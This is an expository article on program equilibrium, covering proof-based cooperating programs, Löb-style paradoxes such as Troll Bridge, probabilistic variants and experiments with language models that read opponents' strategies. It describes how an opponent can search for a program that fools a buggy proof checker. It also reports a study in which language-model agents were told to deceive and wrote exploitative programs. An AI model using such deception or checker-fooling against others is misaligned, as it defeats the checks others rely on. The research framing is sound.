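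Checking that a system has no contradiction within k symbols therefore rules out only opponents whose defection is easy to prove, which isn't enough to establish that DUPOC(k) is safe. Raising k can never make DUPOC exploitable in a sound system, but in an inconsistent one it lowers L − k, and once k exceeds L by a small margin, even DefectBot can exploit DUPOC.

### Faulty proof checkers

A checker can accept an invalid proof even if all the axioms are true. The bound of L − k may then fail, because it assumes that joining two accepted proofs gives another accepted proof. Suppose a bug makes the checker skip a step whenever the opponent's source code contains a certain character. The checker might then accept a short false proof about a very simple defector, which wouldn't need a long calculation, but never accept a proof of 0 = 1.

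DUPOC is especially vulnerable to such bugs because it tries every string. If the checker accepts even one false proof, within k symbols, that a defector cooperates, DUPOC is certain to find it when playing that defector, since no valid proof exists to end the search earlier. The full search is far too slow to carry out, but that may not protect a practical version. If that version reads proofs that opponents supply in their comments, an opponent that has found the bug can supply the false proof.

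Mistakes in the search are much less serious than mistakes in the checker. A search procedure that overlooks valid proofs or suggests nonsense may make DUPOC miss some chances to cooperate, but it can't make DUPOC cooperate with a defector as long as the checker rejects every invalid proof. Duclaux and colleagues, who used language models to write most of their Lean code, rely on the same fact when they argue that a proof's origin doesn't matter once Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has accepted it.

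A designer could require two separately written checkers to accept each proof. An opponent would then need an invalid proof that both accept, and the only loss would be the valid proofs that either checker wrongly rejects. This doesn't help if both checkers use the same false axiom.

### Why the average error rate says little

Suppose a checker accepts a false proof of cooperation for only one defector in a billion, and DUPOC's player loses one point when this happens. The player then loses a billionth of a point on average against a defector chosen at random.

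An opponent's author can deliberately search for a program that fools the checker. They can take a program that defects, add a meaningless comment, and keep changing the comment until the checker accepts a false proof that the program cooperates. If the checker's errors are spread randomly over possible texts, this takes about a billion attempts on average, or 12 days at a thousand attempts per second. Finding the bug by reading the checker's code may be much quicker. Either way, the author then gets 3 from every DUPOC that uses the same checker.

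Players in the program game submit their programs without seeing each other's, but in a program equilibrium, neither player could gain by switching even if they knew what the other had submitted. If even one program can get 3 against DUPOC, two DUPOCs are not in equilibrium, however rare such programs are. Barasz and colleagues note that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, and a weakness in the proof checker is one such feature.

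The average matters more if the errors occur at random on each run, because the opponent's author then can't choose a text that reliably triggers one.

### Valid proofs that mislead

A program can also go wrong when the axioms are true and the checker works correctly. DIMCID(k) defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". When k is large, it defects even against CooperateBot, because any short proof that it will defect also proves this conditional. Critch and colleagues had set this match as an exercise and incorrectly gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

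DIMCID's conditional excludes only the case in which both programs cooperate. DIMCID defects, so that case doesn't arise and the conditional is true. The 2022 answer is tempting because we read the conditional as a claim about what CooperateBot would do if DIMCID cooperated. CooperateBot would cooperate, so on that reading the conditional looks false.

Defecting gets DIMCID a payoff of 3 against CooperateBot but hurts it against DUPOC. Because DIMCID defects, DUPOC can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so DUPOC defects too and each gets 1. Critch and colleagues had left the outcome of that match open, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it.

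Like DIMCID, CIMCIC relies on a conditional about its own cooperation, and a proof that CIMCIC defects would make that conditional vacuously true. But CIMCIC cooperates when it proves its conditional, so if it found a short proof that it defects, it would cooperate. In a sound system, therefore, no such proof is short enough for it to find. DIMCID defects when it proves its conditional, so finding a proof that it defects would cause it to defect, as the proof concluded.

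### The five-and-ten problem

The same thing can happen to an agent that chooses by proving what each of its actions leads to. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own source code. Suppose it takes the $5 if it proves the following sentence, and otherwise takes the $10:

- If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

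Suppose the sentence is provable. Then the agent takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is true because of how the problem is set up, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable, so the agent takes the $5.

Researchers call such a proof spurious. Each step is valid, but the conclusion is true only because the proof leads the agent to reject the $10. DIMCID has the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" means "if I cooperate, I get 0".

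One remedy is to have the agent look at every payoff it can prove for each action and choose the action with the highest. It can easily prove that taking the $10 gives it $10, so it takes the $10. Another remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. As long as the system is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it won't take the $10, so it can't use such a proof to conclude that taking the $10 leads to nothing.

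### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, an online post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that neither remedy solves. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll guards it and will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

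The agent looks for proofs in PA of what each action leads to and picks the action with the highest provable payoff. If it finds nothing better than 0 for crossing, it stays. The following argument, which PA can carry out, shows that it never crosses:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if PA also proves that crossing leads to a better payoff.
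3. PA can verify that the agent crosses, so it proves two different payoffs for the same action and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. That is understandable, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its reason is odd, because it proves that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed, when we would expect it to be unsure what would happen.

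The problem is worse for an agent that uses probabilities. This agent gives probability 1 to anything provable and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, with a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, the expected payoff of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. But a similar argument by Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing leads to a payoff of −10. It would refuse to cross even if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, since it never weighs the risk.

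Experience doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent faces a long series of such bridges and occasionally crosses at random to learn what happens. The troll treats crossing at random as crossing for a bad reason and blows up the bridge. The agent in the post is based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements that improves as more proofs become available. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time. According to the post, which doesn't give the proof, the agent eventually discovers the argument above and stops crossing.

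### Is the agent making a mistake?

A commenter on the post restates the agent's reasoning in a way that makes it seem sensible: if I crossed, I would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so would have proved that my own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and I should stay.

The post's author replies with an example from chess. A player considering a move should first work out what it leads to. A player who instead assumes that only a fool would make the move, and that a fool would play the rest of the game badly, might avoid a good move merely because they had avoided it before. This reasoning is circular, since the move looks foolish only because the player rejects it.

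This reply is more convincing for the agent that uses probabilities. The purely proof-based agent needs a proof before it crosses, and there is no proof that the bridge is safe, so it has a non-circular reason to stay. The agent that uses probabilities could cross as a calculated risk, and it refuses only because of the circular argument.

An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge could correctly infer that its logic had failed. But the agent needs to know whether it would do better to cross, and its decision doesn't affect whether PA is consistent.

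The post accepts, for some variants, the objection that the troll is unfair because any agent does badly when punished for how it thinks. An agent that learns purely by trial and error, without logic, may also fail to cross if the troll punishes its experiments. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses and keeps crossing. Agents that reason logically fail regardless of how confident they are at the start.

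### Can a better rule avoid it?

Changing the agent's default action doesn't solve the problem. If the agent crosses whenever the two actions seem equally good, the troll can treat a tie as another bad reason to cross, and the same argument still applies.

Another proposal was to judge conditionals by the lengths of their proofs, on the assumption that a spurious consequence takes longer to prove than a real one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an earlier form of Troll Bridge as a counterexample to a conjecture of this kind by Scott Garrabrant. One action gives the agent 5, and the other gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. PA proves that the second action leads to 0 but has no proof that it leads to 10, so comparing proof lengths favors the wrong answer.

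Dropping the chicken rule would remove the code that the troll exploits in the probabilistic version, but it would bring back the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to prevent, which *Troll Bridge* considers much more common. The post leaves two possibilities open. Either someone finds a satisfactory account of what would happen if an agent did something it doesn't in fact do, or we accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and agents will remain vulnerable to it.

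A limit on proof length sometimes lets the agent cross. Suppose the agent considers proofs of up to k symbols, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the system has a contradiction of at most n symbols. If k is so much larger than n that the agent can list every string of up to n symbols, it can prove that there is no such contradiction. It then proves that crossing leads to 10, and crosses. If n is larger than the combined length of the proofs in steps 1 to 3, the argument against crossing should work for large k, by the bounded Löb theorem. Between these cases, the outcome may depend on the length of the shortest proof that no such contradiction exists. That length is an open question, and the outcomes of several matches between bounded programs also depend on it. This is only an outline, and a full proof would have to count the symbols in each step.

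DUPOC avoids this problem because it searches for a proof of an unconditional statement about its opponent, not a statement about what would happen if DUPOC cooperated. A proof that DUPOC won't cooperate doesn't make the unconditional statement true. An agent that chooses its action by comparing payoffs has to consider an action it doesn't take. Any statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff" is then true in logic, whatever the payoff, because the agent doesn't take that action.

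## Can programs that make random mistakes still cooperate?

A proof-based program can make random mistakes, such as overlooking a valid proof, accepting an invalid one, or deciding on one action and carrying out the other. These happen on some runs and not others, unlike the errors caused by a false axiom or a bug in a proof checker, which an opponent can exploit because they occur in the same way every time.

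With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, a player gets 1 point, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. A player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y therefore gets 1 − x + 2y points on average, a formula that helps compare these mistakes.

Suppose k is large and DUPOC(k) makes one of these mistakes in 1% of its runs. Suppose also that the mistake is part of the program's description, so any proof about the program has to allow for it.

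| Mistake, in 1% of runs | Two copies of DUPOC(k) | Payoff to each | DUPOC(k)'s payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts an invalid proof | Always cooperate | 2 | 0.99 |
| Overlooks a valid proof | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Carries out the wrong action | Try to defect, and cooperate by accident in 1% of runs | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Accepting invalid proofs matters only against opponents that defect. It doesn't stop copies of DUPOC(k) from cooperating with each other. If "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy on every run" has a proof of at most k symbols, the program always finds it and always cooperates, so the bounded Löb theorem applies as before.

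Copies of a program that sometimes overlooks proofs never cooperate with each other, even though overlooking a proof only makes a program too cautious. If there were a proof that the program cooperates on every run, the program would overlook it in, say, 1% of runs and defect. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which can't happen in a sound system. So there is no such proof, and both copies defect every time. The same argument applies to a program that sometimes carries out the wrong action.

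This argument holds however small the chance of error is. A program that defects by accident once in a trillion runs doesn't cooperate on every run, so nobody can prove that it does. A strict DUPOC, which requires certainty, defects against it.

This happens only if the programs' source code describes the error. If a hardware fault reverses 1% of actions and the source code does not mention it, the usual proof still works. Both programs choose to cooperate, each choice is carried out 99% of the time, and each player gets 1.99 on average. Adding an accurate description of the fault to the programs would lower this average to 1.01.

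### Asking for a high probability

The obvious fix is to stop requiring proof that the opponent is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues define PDUPOC(k, q), a probabilistic version of DUPOC. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects.

Although the program acts randomly, the statement it tries to prove, such as "The opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.95", is either true or false, so the ordinary bounded Löb theorem applies. Let p(k) be the sentence "PDUPOC(k, q) cooperates with its copy with probability at least q". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program cooperates with probability q, which makes p(k) true. As with DUPOC, it follows that p(k) is true for every sufficiently large k.

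Each copy then defects with probability 1 − q. The chance that at least one defects is at most 2(1 − q), so they both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If their random choices are independent, they both cooperate with probability q². Critch and colleagues state the result for q of at least 0.5, since the lower bound 2q − 1 is negative, and therefore useless, for smaller q.

| q | Both cooperate, at least | Both cooperate, if independent | Average payoff to each |
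|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9801 | 1.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9025 | 1.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The average payoff is 1 − q + 2q = 1 + q whether or not the random choices are independent. Correlation changes how often the two programs defect together, but with these payoffs the gains and losses cancel out.

Critch and colleagues present this as an answer to people who ask whether the cooperation results depend on the rigidity of logic. It is a good answer as far as actions are concerned, but PDUPOC still needs a sound proof system and a correct lower bound on how often its opponent will cooperate.

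### How reliable does a program have to be?

PDUPOC randomises on purpose and hits its target probability exactly. A program with real faults has some reliability r, the probability that it cooperates when the proof it searches for exists. For example, a program that finds such a proof 97% of the time, and then carries out its decision 98% of the time, has a reliability of about 0.95.

If r is at least q, a proof of p(k) still makes p(k) true, and two copies each cooperate with probability r. If r is below q, the program would cooperate too rarely for p(k) to be true even after finding a proof, so no proof exists and both copies try to defect. Suppose q is 0.95 and the program's only fault is that it sometimes carries out the wrong action. Each player gets an average of 1.95 if this happens 5% of the time, but only 1.06 if it happens 6% of the time.

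PDUPOC has no margin for faults, because it tries to cooperate with only the probability it requires of its copy. If that probability is 0.95 and the machine reverses 1% of its actions, PDUPOC actually cooperates with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. This is below the required 0.95, so cooperation fails. A designer who expects faults should therefore have the program always try to cooperate once it finds its proof, and set q somewhat below the resulting probability of cooperation.

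When the two programs differ, each has to be at least as reliable as the other requires. For example, a program that has a reliability of 0.97 but requires 0.99 can't cooperate with a copy of itself, though it can cooperate with a program that has a reliability of 0.995 and requires only 0.95.

Leaving a margin between r and q lets an opponent gain by defecting more often. Suppose a program demands that its opponent cooperate with probability at least 0.95, and itself cooperates with probability 0.99. Against a copy, it gets 1.99. An opponent that deliberately defects just often enough to cooperate with probability 0.95 would get 1 − 0.95 + 1.98 = 2.03, and the program would get 1 − 0.99 + 1.90 = 1.91. In general, the opponent can gain r − q over what a copy would get, and the program loses twice that amount.

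With no margin, an opponent that provably cooperates with probability q or more gets at most 1 + q against PDUPOC, and any other opponent gets at most 1. Two PDUPOCs are therefore in program equilibrium when k is large. Whenever PDUPOC finds its proof, it gets at least 1 + q on average, although it can get 0 in a single match. DUPOC never gets 0 in a sound system without errors.

All of this requires programs to be reliable for the particular proof and opponent involved. A program that overlooks 3% of proofs on average might overlook the proof of cooperation every time.

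### When the reasoning itself is uncertain

PDUPOC proves statements about probabilities. A reasoner might instead have no proof, only a degree of confidence that the other program will cooperate. We can write Bel(x) for "the reasoner gives x a probability of at least 0.9" and ask whether Löb's theorem still holds with Bel in place of the box.

Löb's theorem fails when the box means "is highly probable" instead of "is provable", as Abram Demski's post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) recalls. Its proof relies on combining an implication with its first half inside the box, and this is one step that breaks. If x → y and x are both provable, so is y. But if each has probability 0.9, y may have probability only 0.8. For example, among ten equally likely cases, x could be true in the first nine and y in the first eight. The implication x → y then fails only in the ninth case, so it has probability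 0.9, as x does, but y has probability 0.8.

A reasoner that uses probabilities doesn't face the obstacle to trusting itself that Löb's theorem creates for proof systems, but it also loses the usual argument for cooperation.

Payor's lemma, the alternative to Löb's theorem with a six-line proof, makes weaker demands. Its probabilistic form is:

- If the system proves Bel(Bel(x) → x) → x, then it proves x.

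The original six-line proof still works if Bel has two properties. First, whatever the system proves has probability 1, so the reasoner gives it at least 0.9. Second, if the system proves x → y, then y is at least as probable as x, so Bel(x) implies Bel(y). Both are ordinary facts about probability. The proof never has to derive y from x and x → y when both are merely likely.

Demski said the result might be too good to be true and asked readers to check it. Yudhister Kumar then derived the lemma in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, using a logic that Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2012. In that logic, sentences can refer to their own probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two given numbers, the logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, although it may leave the exact value uncertain. Asked about possible contradictions,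 Kumar pointed out that the logic is known to be consistent, so a lemma derived in it can't cause any.

For a group, x is the statement "all members cooperate", and each member may require a different degree of confidence in it. According to a comment under Kumar's post, the group cooperates when the evidence exceeds every member's threshold. If the thresholds are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the evidence has to exceed 0.95, the threshold of the most cautious member.

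The lemma doesn't cover accidental defection, because it concludes that the system proves x, and no sound system can prove "all members cooperate" if one of them might defect by mistake. Instead, x would have to be the statement that all members cooperate with some high probability, as in PDUPOC. The lemma also requires probabilities that are 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one, and no program can compute such an assignment for all of arithmetic. The result therefore describes an idealised reasoner, much as the first FairBot did. *Payor's Lemma*, an online reference entry last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a possibility rather than an established result.

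### Not knowing which program the opponent is

A program may also reason perfectly but be uncertain which program it is facing. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code. The belief assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might be.

The threshold version of DUPOC considers each possible opponent in turn and searches for a proof that the opponent would cooperate with a program it had fully identified. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, called the program's caution. For example, a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if it assigns a probability of 0.9 to DUPOC and 0.1 to DefectBot.

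This program is exploitable even though every proof it finds is valid, because the proofs are about opponents it might be facing, and the actual opponent may be a different one. In the example, if the actual opponent is DefectBot, the program cooperates and gets 0.

How much this matters depends on whether a player can defect without changing the information the other program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do so, the equilibria in which neither player randomises between programs have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, testing a program on a few inputs won't prevent this if its author can make it cooperate on those inputs and defect in the real match.

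To see how much information programs need to cooperate, they used the same eight programs as in their study of populations, with payoffs of 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The signals reflected either how similarly the programs behave or how similar their code is.

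More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared at a transparency of 0.14 with signals about behaviour and 0.07 with signals about code. At a caution of 0.8 with signals about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 1, both kinds of signal had to identify the opponent completely.

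DUPOC finds a proof of cooperation for only three of the eight programs: itself, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. If all eight are equally likely, the probability that the opponent is one of these three is 3/8, or 0.375. A weak signal can raise this probability above 0.5 when the opponent is a DUPOC, but raising it to 0.9 takes a much stronger signal.

The low figures of 0.14 and 0.07 are probably too encouraging. With only eight fixed programs available, a player who wants to defect has to choose one that looks noticeably different from DUPOC. A player who could write any program could change the action DUPOC returns after finding a proof, which would produce a program that always defects but differs from DUPOC by one symbol. The thresholds also depend on every hinge being false, so that the programs can't find certain proofs about failed searches. If the hinges are true, full cooperation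 still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

### Cooperating with programs that are similar

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and others considered programs that receive much less information than a belief over programs. Each receives only one number, which measures how much the two programs differ. As Duclaux and colleagues describe these games, each program turns that number into a probability of cooperating. CliqueBot is an extreme case, which cooperates when the difference is zero and defects otherwise. A more tolerant program could also cooperate when the difference is small.

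The number doesn't prove what the opponent will do, so cooperation depends on how well it reflects behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) says that the 2023 work assumes a credible signal and doesn't settle how to construct one.

Kundu and colleagues define a related equilibrium for players who can't read each other's code. Let b be the probability that, if one player departs from a shared strategy, the other departs in the same way. The strategy is an equilibrium if, given b, no player can raise their expected payoff by departing from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, a player who departs from mutual cooperation gets 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2b. Cooperation is an equilibrium if this is at most 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so b has to be at least 1/2. When b is 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium,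 and when b is 1 the players act as exact copies.

Unlike in the program game, a player's choice here can't cause the other player to act differently. It is only evidence about what a similar player will choose. Under evidential decision theory, a player should act on that evidence, while under causal decision theory the player should ignore it, which makes defection always better.

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models choose in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt gives their similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

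With a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity but never at the highest levels. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

In many of their written explanations, the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player takes the same action. Whether to cooperate then depends on what the other player does the rest of the time. The models most often assumed that it defects, which, with the payoffs used here, makes cooperating better when the score is above 1/2. A few assumed that it takes the opposite action, which raises the threshold to 3/4.

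The models didn't check whether the score was meaningful. Three cooperated to some extent even when told the score was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were pure noise. Some also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. A defector that could obtain a high score would therefore do well against most of them. Letting models judge similarity themselves doesn't solve this, because they systematically rated their own reasoning as highly similar to another model's.

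### Language models that read strategies

Language models can also read an opponent's program and estimate what it will do without needing a proof, though they are limited and make mistakes. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's source code, attempts at analysis went so badly that the top three entrants ignored the code and played randomly.

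Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the programs. It was still right for 84.2% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying mainly on helpful names. The models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices.

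An accuracy of 88% still leaves about 29 programs misread. If a program relied on such a reader and the errors were random, it would cooperate with a suitable opponent only 88% of the time, which is too rarely for an opponent that requires 95%. The actual errors may be worse than random ones, because an opponent could deliberately trigger them. The test also covered behaviour towards a fixed opponent but not the circular case, in which each program's action depends on what it concludes about the other.

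Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. In each of ten runs, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote and revised programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program. At each stage, the programs played ten rounds, with payoffs of 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

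The deceptive agents wrote the most programs that tried to exploit the opponent, but didn't score much higher than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

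This is weak evidence that reading source code produces cooperation. The programs inspected their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less later, when the agents had settled on simple rules that respond to earlier moves. Such rules can support cooperation in a repeated game without access to code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write a best response to an opponent's code, and improved it with feedback from payoffs and software tests. They report success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, which require less trust than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

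Glass's experiment comes closer to the circular case, although it isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. One player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. The strategies are short texts in ordinary English, and a language model decides what the dictator's text implies. Glass had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy paired with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of its 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched 78.

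The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and keeping are both consistent with the text, and the model chose sharing. Two DUPOCs raise a similar question, but in their case the bounded Löb theorem shows that they cooperate.

Glass attributes this to the judge rather than to the strategy, and notes that misreadings replace missing proofs as the source of failure. A change of wording that doesn't affect behaviour is less likely to prevent cooperation, but the judge may mistake a cooperative strategy for a hostile one. The high agreement between the three judges shows that they read the texts consistently, but not that they read them correctly. In each tournament, a single model also made the decisions for both sides. Two players who relied on different models might resolve Mirror's circular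 rule differently, and then one would share while the other kept everything.
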